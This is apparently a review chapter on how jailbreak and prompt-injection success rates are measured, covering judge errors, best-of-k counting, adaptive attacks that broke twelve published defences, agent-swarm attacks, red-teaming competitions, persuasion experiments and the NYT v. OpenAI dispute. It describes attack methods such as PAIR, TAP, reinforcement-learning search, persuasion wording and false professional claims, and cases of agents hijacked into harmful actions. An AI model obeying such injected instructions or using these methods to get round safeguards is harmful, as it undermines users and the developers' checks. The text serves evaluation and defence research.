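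Judges treat systems differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harm, but rarely made that mistake on other models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models.

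Counting the best of many responses makes false positives much more damaging, because one is enough to count the whole attempt on a goal as a success. If all k responses are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, a judge with false-positive rate FPR will report a success with probability 1 − (1 − FPR)^k. This is the same formula as before, so the same table applies. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would report a success for 98% of sets of 392 harmless responses, but for only 1% of single harmless responses. To keep false successes below 5% with 392 responses, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 7,600.

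The 98% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is the worst realistic case. A judge that misreads one response to a request will tend to misread similar ones, so its mistakes fall on fewer requests. If it repeated every mistake across all 392 responses to a request, the false-success rate would stay at 1%. The true rate lies between 1% and 98%, and an evaluator can find it only by checking the judge on whole sets of responses.

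Using a model other than the judge to pick the winning response may not help much. If the two models make the same mistakes, the first will tend to pick responses that the judge misclassifies. Huang and colleagues used a separate scoring model, but they had trained it in the same way as their judge, on different data from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues had the judge pick the response as well, the success rate was only modestly higher.

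In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three recent Anthropic models and had a scorer flag apparent successes during each search. A panel of five judges from different companies then reviewed them, and a success counted only if at least four agreed. Depending on the model and the attack, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes.

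The lowest figure came from PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, on Claude Opus 4.8. The confirmed counts imply that the scorer flagged about 49% of the PAIR attempts on that model and about 16% of the attempts by TAP, which explores a branching tree of prompts. The panel confirmed 7.7% of the PAIR attempts and 8.5% of the TAP attempts as successful. The scorer therefore made PAIR look three times as effective as TAP, when the two were about equally effective. The confirmed rates are also inexact, because one panel member judged 20% of the flagged responses harmful and another judged 66.5% harmful.

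One could instead require repeated verdicts to agree. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak only if the judge labelled it harmful ten times out of ten, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. They tested only ten prompts, so one changed result moves a rate by ten points. The stricter rule also biases success rates downwards, because a judge that correctly labels a harmful response 90% of the time, independently on each try, will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

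### "Harmful" requests that were harmless

The list of goals can be faulty as well. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first attempt, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found many of the requests innocuous. The adult-content category, for example, includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how the subscription model of adult websites works.

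They examined the ten requests about political activities most closely, comparing each with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as writing scripts for campaign calls, so a model can answer yes without doing it. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Chu and colleagues also published sample responses from Llama 3, which refused the one request that clearly broke the policy.

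Harmless requests raise every attack's score and make attacks look more alike. Suppose 20% of the goals are harmless and models always comply with them. An attack that achieves 10% of the harmful goals will then score 28%, and one that achieves 50% will score 60%, so a fivefold difference shrinks to about twofold. The 0.83 for plain repetition and the 0.88 for the best jailbreak both come from this list of requests, so both probably include a good deal of compliance with harmless requests.

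Comparisons between categories of requests are even less reliable, because nobody has made the requests equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A higher attack success rate for political requests than for violent ones may only mean that the political requests were milder.

### Why count the best attempt at all

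Best-of-k counting is still appropriate for claims about a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. The right quantity to estimate is then the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the one-shot rate is misleading. Feng and colleagues argue that testing a model once per request underestimates the risk because attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for prompt injection at several numbers of attempts, according to VentureBeat. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200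 attempts failed.

Some cases must be far harder to break than others, because about a fifth of them were still unbroken after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would be enough to break a case 98% of the time. Reporting both the one-attempt and 200-attempt rates shows how much repeated attempts help without making a single attack look far more dangerous than it is.

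The right k depends on the attacker. Each attempt costs money, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider could notice and block someone who sends many nearly identical prompts. The attacker also has to recognise the successful response. Someone who wants an insult can recognise one at a glance, but someone who wants technical instructions and can't tell correct ones from plausible nonsense gains much less from having 392 answers to choose from. A best-of-k rate for a fixed method also doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed if they redesigned the method against a particular defence.

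Papers have used the name "Top-1" for two ways of taking the best of several attack templates. One counts a goal as achieved if any template works on it. The other calculates a success rate for each template and reports the highest. If one template works on half the goals and a second works on the other half, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) warn that a developer who sees only the best single configuration may fix that one and miss requests that still succeed with other configurations.

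When a researcher uses the same requests to pick the best template and to measure its published success rate, noise tends to inflate that rate. Suppose 20 templates all have a true success rate of 50% and the researcher tries each on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the best template will score about 63% on average. The researcher can remove this inflation by testing the chosen template on new requests.

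### What a report has to disclose

A reader can't interpret a success rate without knowing k and whether the percentage counts goals or attempts. In Franco's study, for example, six fixed ways of disguising a request led to 80 confirmed successes against Claude Opus 4.8 in 46,956 attempts, a rate of 0.17%. TAP's rate was 8.5%, about 50 times higher. But each of the 7,826 goals counts six times in the first rate and once in the second, even though TAP may try many prompts on a goal. If the 80 successes were all on different goals, the disguises achieved 1.0% of the goals. TAP is still far stronger, but its rate per goal could be as little as eight times higher.

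The report should also state the whole budget, because attacks that sample the same number of responses can use different amounts of computation. GCG needs heavy computation to produce its one prompt, and other attacks make many calls to a helper model. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. Results from small test sets also need a margin of error. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%.

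Many attacks stop as soon as a scorer reports a success. If the scorer is wrong, the search ends on a harmless response and a better judge later records a failure, even though the attack might have succeeded if it had continued. PAIR stopped early in this way in Franco's study. The scorer's 49% success rate on Claude Opus 4.8 was therefore too high, but the confirmed rate of 7.7% may well be too low.

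Readers also need to know who picked the winning response and whether the same model helped build the attack. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3 wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack and was also one of the three evaluators. The persuasion attack had the highest average success rate of the eight attacks under Qwen3's scoring, at 52.7%, but 6.7% under the trained classifier's. Qwen3's dual role may not be the cause, since the two evaluators disagreed about other attacks too, but an independent final judge would have removed the doubt.

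The baseline should be the unmodified request, run with the same sampling settings and the same number of attempts, k, as the attack. Researchers should also keep every response, including the failures, so that others can calculate the success rate for any smaller k, apply a better judge, or remove requests that turn out to be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough for this.

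## Defences tested by attackers who adapt to them

Developers usually test a language model defence by running a published list of jailbreaks or prompt injections against the defended model and reporting the share that succeed, which is often close to zero. The list is a static test set, and people kept each attack because it had worked on some earlier model.

A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is hard to interpret, because attacks chosen for an older model's failures may have little to do with the new model's failures. The developer may also have trained the defence on the same attacks or similar ones. A defence that only blocked the exact strings on the list would get a perfect score, but an attacker who changed one word would get through as easily as if there were no defence.

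In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the system under test responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Twelve defences, four ways to search

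The 12 defences were of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add protective wording to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose sight of it.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.
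- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden key that the model should still be able to repeat after reading the untrusted text.

All the attacks repeated a loop of proposing candidate inputs, trying them on the defended system and revising the most promising. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to decide what to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. In a guided random search, a language model writes variations on earlier attempts and a second model scores them. The last method was a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring rule instead of the defence.

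Attacks found by reinforcement learning got past RPO on 98% of harmful requests, Circuit Breakers on all of them, and StruQ in every case tested. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel had been reported to miss almost no attacks, but the attacker could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

The most complete results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work with tools such as email and a calendar. The table compares one fixed attack template from the benchmark with a guided search of up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

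| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
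| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that the fixed template never worked on that model, even with no defence, so a developer could have added a useless defence and reported an attack success rate of zero. The search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. It succeeded less often against some of the defences, and the defences may account for part of that difference, although Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a lot between runs of the search.

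PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of the attacks it stopped may therefore have been blocked because it also blocks a lot of harmless input.

These 12 defences aren't a random sample, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of all defences an adaptive attacker could break. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study shows that a defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail almost completely against adaptive ones, and that this can happen with four quite different designs.

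Adaptive attacks had already broken defences for image classifiers, where an attacker alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner circumvented several defences in 2018 and warned that they gave a false sense of security, and Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published a study of adaptive attacks on such defences in 2020. In the 2025 study, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues note that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training on attacks gave meaningful protection only when developers generated new attacks during training, and only against attacks of that type. Algorithms that needed little computation attacked image classifiers far better than any human could, but in 2025 expert humans still often beat algorithms at attacking language models.

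### An average and a maximum

Write p_D(a) for the chance that attack a succeeds against the defended system D. A test on a fixed list of attacks a₁, …, aₙ estimates an average:

static rate = [p_D(a₁) + … + p_D(aₙ)] / n

A claim of robustness concerns a maximum. Let A(D, B) be the set of attacks that an attacker with budget B can find against D. Then

worst case = max p_D(a), over all a in A(D, B)

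The defence D appears twice in the second expression because it changes both how well each attack works and which attacks the attacker finds. In the first expression, the list of attacks stays the same whatever D is. If the attacker has several goals, the worst case is the maximum for each goal, averaged over the goals. Unlike the best-of-k rate in the previous section, which covers repeated tries with a fixed method, this worst case allows the attacker to change the method after every reply.

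The average success rate across a list of attacks can be near zero even when the maximum is 100%. If 999 of the 1,000 attacks on a list never work and one always does, the average is 0.1% and the maximum is 100%. Adding 9,000 more useless attacks cuts the average to 0.01% but doesn't change the maximum, so a developer can improve the static rate just by adding attacks that fail.

The true average success rate of a fixed list of attacks can't exceed the maximum an attacker could achieve, as long as the attacker could also use the attacks on the list. A high static rate is therefore evidence that a defence is weak, but a low one may only mean that the list left out stronger attacks. An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on that maximum, since the search may have missed a stronger attack. This is why Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense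 is broken".

### The rule of three and an attacker who learns

A developer might reply that thousands of failed attacks must count for something. Statisticians do have a rule for this. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a fixed population and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

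p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then no more than about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure bound it at about 1%. This is the rule of three.

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that future inputs will come from the same population as the tested ones. Neither assumption holds when the attacker learns, because each attempt depends on the replies to earlier ones and the chance of success can rise as the search goes on.

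A random guess at a lock's four-digit code succeeds one time in 10,000, so 300 random guesses will almost certainly all fail. Applying the rule of three to those failures gives the correct conclusion that random guesses succeed less than 1% of the time. But if the lock lights up each correct digit, someone who tries 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 will know the whole code after nine guesses and can open the lock on the tenth. The 1% bound still holds for random guesses, but it doesn't apply to this attacker.

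In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack other AI models in 100 simulated scenarios. The attackers tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked on each scenario in teams and shared notes. Developers often add protections outside the model, but the researchers switched these off for the Gemini targets.

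Three of the attacking models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries per scenario. With no breaks in 100 scenarios, the rule of three would put the share of breakable scenarios at about 3% or less. Counting all 15,000 queries as separate trials would give a bound of 0.02% per query. But when Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of 320. The 3% bound may well hold for new scenarios of the same sort, attacked by the same weak models with the same budget, but it fails against a better attacker. Running the weak models on more scenarios would have tightened the bound without making it apply to better attackers.

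An attacker can also carry what it learns from one scenario to the next. In one variation, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, Gemini 4 Argon broke 65% of scenarios without a record of strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios, and 95% when it could keep one.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The exception was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three again gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but the better reason to trust the filter is that an attacker's prompts can't change how ordinary code works. A secret might still get out in a form that the code doesn't look for.

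An adaptive attack can also fail because its search was poor. *RAISED* (2026) tests an adaptive attack on the defence of the same name and on other defences. In most cases, the attacker never got a single success to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### Making adaptive tests fair

Tests that use adaptive attacks instead of fixed ones still involve selection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged across the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%, a gap of 20 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

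However, the two rates come from different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks require far more resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, choosing cases where at least one simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. They selected a separate set for each model. They disclose this and wanted a demanding test, but selecting cases by predicted response can raise the adaptive rate for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

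The effect could be large. Against PIGuard, the best fixed attack succeeded in 24 of the 420 cases and the best adaptive attack in 20 of the 40. If the 40 cases included 20 of the fixed attack's 24 successes, it would have matched the adaptive attack on them, but that is unlikely. For MELON the counts are 25 and 12, so the 40 cases would need to include only about half of the fixed attack's successes. Adaptation probably explains a good part of the 20 points, and running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much.

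The adaptive attacks in this study were also fairly weak. With no defence on Qwen3-4B, six simple fixed attacks had together broken all 40 cases, but the best adaptive attack on the undefended model broke only 57.5% of them. The 41.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the worst case, even for these defences on this model.

A fair adaptive test should let the attacker use old attacks as well as new ones. The adaptive benchmark in *AutoDojo* (2026) restored a good deal of attack success against most defences that had stopped fixed attacks. In a few cases, though, it succeeded less often than the fixed attacks, because its rules required every new attack to differ from the ones it started with.

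Defences are hard to compare fairly because a defence looks worse when a researcher searches harder for attacks against it. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, gave every condition the same search effort to avoid this. They tested whether presenting untrusted answers as the output of a software tool helps protect AI judges that grade other models' answers. Developers train models to give tool output little authority, so one would expect this to work.

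For each combination of model, task and prompt layout, Gros and Gleave ran 18 searches, using three attacking models with six random starts each. Each search had seven turns to find a text that would fool the judge, and tested its candidates on 20 items. They then scored the best candidate from each search on 60 other items. Using new items avoids the inflated scores that result from choosing a candidate and measuring it on the same data.

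Presenting the answer as tool output mostly did not help. Attack success was higher with the tool layout in 29 of 60 comparisons, lower in one, and the difference was unclear in 30. When GPT-5.4 graded school mathematics, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with everything in one ordinary message and 60% with the tool layout. A plain warning in the instructions not to trust the answer reduced the rate to 2%.

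These rates are averages over 18 searches, whose results varied widely. With the tool layout, a quarter of the searches against GPT-5.4 reached about 97% or more, and a real attacker would use one of those. So Gros and Gleave claim only to have found which layouts are easier to attack, not how bad the worst case is. Their attacking models may also be better at beating one layout than another, even with equal effort on each.

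Scoring on new items suits their question because the attacker needed one text that worked on every item. An attacker who wants to hijack one email assistant only needs the attack to work on that assistant, so a test of that attack can rightly count success on the scenario the attacker searched on, as Nasr and colleagues did.

It also helps to decide before a test what its results will mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that monitor an agent's actions from outside the model, and states in advance what to conclude if the defences hold or fail. The attacker knows the defence's rules, and the tester reports how much useful work the agent still does and how often it has to ask the user for approval.

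### What a public competition can measure

Public competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful, in most scenarios without its final reply revealing this. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

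The successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts submitted for judging, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it. Both percentages depend on how many poor attempts people made, as well as on the models.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with successful attacks in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Contestants still found successful attacks for 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the main rounds, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and contestants found successful attacks for all 37 behaviours. The share of behaviours is closer to the worst case because one successful attack is enough for a behaviour to count. More attempts can only raise that share, so 35% is a minimum for Claude Opus 4.5 under the contest's rules.

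Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so the rates are a plausible ceiling for attackers of similar skill. However, a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed them.

The comparison between models is better supported, because the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the ranking stayed much the same throughout. Defences are harder to compare this way. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how they attacked.

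The competition also shows that a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Claude Opus 4.5 only on the attacks from Qwen3 VL would have reported a success rate of zero. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

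### If every defence can fall

Some developers will object that no defence could pass such a test, because an attacker with unlimited time should eventually get through, and that a test every defence fails can't separate good defences from bad ones. Nasr and colleagues are partly open to this objection, because they assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power and say they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break.

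Their attacks used limited resources, though. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. They accept that a defence may rely on the computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if current technology can't provide that much, so a defence that can be broken in a few days on rented hardware doesn't qualify.

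That standard seems too strict for many practical purposes. Burglars can break most door locks, but people still buy them because a slow or noisy burglary is less attractive. A test can measure this kind of protection if it states the attacker's budget. Using the same attacker with 150 queries per scenario, Kurakin and colleagues broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% and Gemini 4 Argon in 13%. With the full 320 queries, they broke them in 99%, 90% and 34%. The models clearly differed even under adaptive testing, and reporting both budgets shows how quickly their protection weakens as the attacker makes more queries.

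In one task of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would mean roughly 28 times as many attempts per success. Needing more attempts deters attackers if every failure risks alerting the victim, but much less if they can rent the same model, practise in private and send only the version that works. Private practice seems to help, because when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again.

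The other common answer is to add layers of defence. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks written without regard to them, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those attacks get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both at once, and Nasr and colleagues kept succeeding against several filters combined. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

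Layers of defence help more when they don't all depend on the model recognising an attack. A developer can limit which actions an agent may take, or have the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted, although the second approach suits only some tasks. Kurakin and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues both recommend protections of this kind in addition to training the model.

Evaluators should attack the layers of defence together and state the attacker's budget. Kurakin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external protections switched on, and their attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 queries. The success rate against the same model without those protections was 99%, but the scenarios, attacking model and budget all differed, so these results don't show how much the protections contributed.

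## Users who choose their words by anticipating the reply

The attackers in the last section ran automated searches or competed for prize money. Ordinary users do a slower version of the same thing by hand. Someone whose question is refused tries other words, remembers which ones worked and perhaps tells other people. Some time after a model's release, part of its traffic therefore comes from people who can roughly predict how it will respond and choose their words accordingly. As a result, a measured rate can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

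### The rule comes first, then the people

Engineers met this problem in spam filters long before chatbots. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that in spam and fraud, an adversary alters the data to get past the classifier (the rule that sorts inputs into categories). Most methods of learning from data assume that the process producing the data is unaffected by whoever is analysing it, so a classifier can get worse rapidly once it is in use. A later paper with the same main title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), gives the example of fraudsters who find that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

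In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that an attacker knows a classifier's rule in advance, which they considered unrealistic, and studied how an attacker can learn enough about the classifier to get past it. Chatbot users are mostly in this position. They aren't told the rule, but they can learn what to change from a refusal that gives reasons.

*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, covers people who may be perfectly honest. The paper describes a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) every possible application. Contestant, who stands for the whole population of applicants, sees the rule and may change each application x into another one, y, at a cost c(x, y). The best choice of y is the one that maximises

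f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant who would be rejected changes the application if a change costing less than 2 would get it accepted, and otherwise submits it unchanged. Jury's score is the share of applicants for whom f(y), the decision on the submitted application, matches the correct decision about x, the original application.

Jury therefore shouldn't pick the rule that is most accurate on the original applications. If applicants can easily add ten points to a score, Jury does better to raise the pass mark by about ten points, though a deserving applicant who doesn't inflate their score may then fail. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, computing even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026)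 shows that even locally optimal rules are hard to find, under a standard assumption about computation.

### A claimed profession

Suppose a model answers a question about dangerous drug doses only if the user claims to be a nurse. In the first month, 100 users make the claim, and 5 of them are lying. A developer who investigated would report that 5% of claims are false.

Another 100 users who were refused when they asked the same question then hear about this, and each adds a false claim to the question. Now 105 of the 200 claims, or 52.5%, are false.

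The model still answers every message that contains the claim, so a static test set would give identical results in both months. Dividing out the selection weights doesn't help either, because the same sentence came from a liar 5% of the time in the first month and more than half the time in the second. The developer has to investigate again, and can expect the new figure to become outdated too.

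How far the rate moves depends on how hard the claim is to make. Typing it takes a few seconds, but if the model accepted it only through a hospital's own system, where staff log in, most of the 100 newcomers would presumably give up. Some newcomers may be real nurses who hadn't thought to mention their job. If 30 of them are, 75 of the 200 claims are false (37.5%), and the rule now lets through 30 people it used to turn away by mistake. So a rise in the number of users who say the right words isn't by itself a sign of abuse.

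### What a change of wording can gain

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, measured how much users can increase a model's compliance by rewording a request. They took seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as authority, scarcity and shared identity, and wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control prompt for each. They used these to ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make the local anaesthetic lidocaine, both of which it was supposed to refuse. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and prompt version, and a language model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

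Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The averages cover very different results:

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Drug, control | Drug, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
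| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

The most surprising results are in the control columns. All seven control prompts for the drug contain the same question and are meant to lack the persuasive element, yet compliance with them ranges from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental wording changed compliance as much as any principle of persuasion did. A user with no theory of influence could have tried a few phrasings and found one that worked nearly every time.

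This also means that the sample is smaller than it looks. If each conversation counts as a separate observation, the average gain of 39 percentage points has a margin of error of about one point. But Meincke and colleagues tested only 14 pairs of prompts, and the gain ranged from roughly zero to 99 points between pairs. Treating the pairs as a sample of the prompts they might have written gives a margin of around 20 points. Persuasive wording almost certainly helped, but the size of the average gain is very uncertain. Meincke and colleagues call the result an existence proof and warn against using it to rank the principles. When they tried three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 conversations, the gain fell to 28 points.

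In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models that reason before they answer. They ran 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, with 500 in each experimental condition. Using a persuasion principle raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

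After a pilot run, the researchers in this second study chose substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, since a prompt can't raise compliance that is already at 100%, but the size of the gain depends on that choice. The 16-point rise, from 35.3% to 51.3%, roughly doubles the odds of compliance. If persuasion also doubled the odds for a substance that models explain only 1% of the time, compliance would rise to about 2%, a gain of one point.

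Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that newer models appear harder to sway, which fits the fall in the gain from 39 points in the earlier study to 16 in the later one. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the earlier study also included an easier request, the insult. That can't explain much of the fall, because the earlier study's gain on the drug request alone was 38 points. But the substances, prompts and grading scale also differed, so the two studies don't isolate the effect of newer models.

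Neither experiment measures how many users write this way. If one in ten people making such requests used persuasive wording, the overall compliance rate would be 36.9% based on the 2026 figures, barely above the control rate. If everyone did, it would be 51.3%, and higher if they kept whichever wording worked.

### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. Exhibit J of the complaint lists 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles nearly word for word. The argument about how the newspaper obtained these examples is probably the best-documented public dispute over selected prompts.

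OpenAI (2024) replied in January that such "regurgitation" was a rare bug. It said the Times seemed to have put long excerpts of articles into its prompts, and had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. In February, OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the suit and accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way". The legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes the motion at length in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024).

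The Times called OpenAI's claim that it had hacked ChatGPT irrelevant and false. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI's motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024) includes extracts from its reply, in which the Times said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had needed to do so only because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a similar reply, that the supposed hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products".

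#### Possible or common

OpenAI's objection barely weakens the claim that the model *can* reproduce articles, since a model doesn't write several paragraphs of a particular news story by luck. Only text beyond what the tester pasted into the prompt counts as evidence, which is why both sides care about how long the excerpts are.

The exhibit doesn't establish that copying is *common*. If OpenAI is right about the number of attempts and the exhibit contains every success, 100 successes in 20,000 to 90,000 attempts is a rate of between 0.1% and 0.5%, even for someone trying to produce copies. The Times's defence of its method doesn't address this. Starting from an article's opening sentences may be fair, since a reader stopped by a paywall can see those sentences, but we still need to know how often readers do it.

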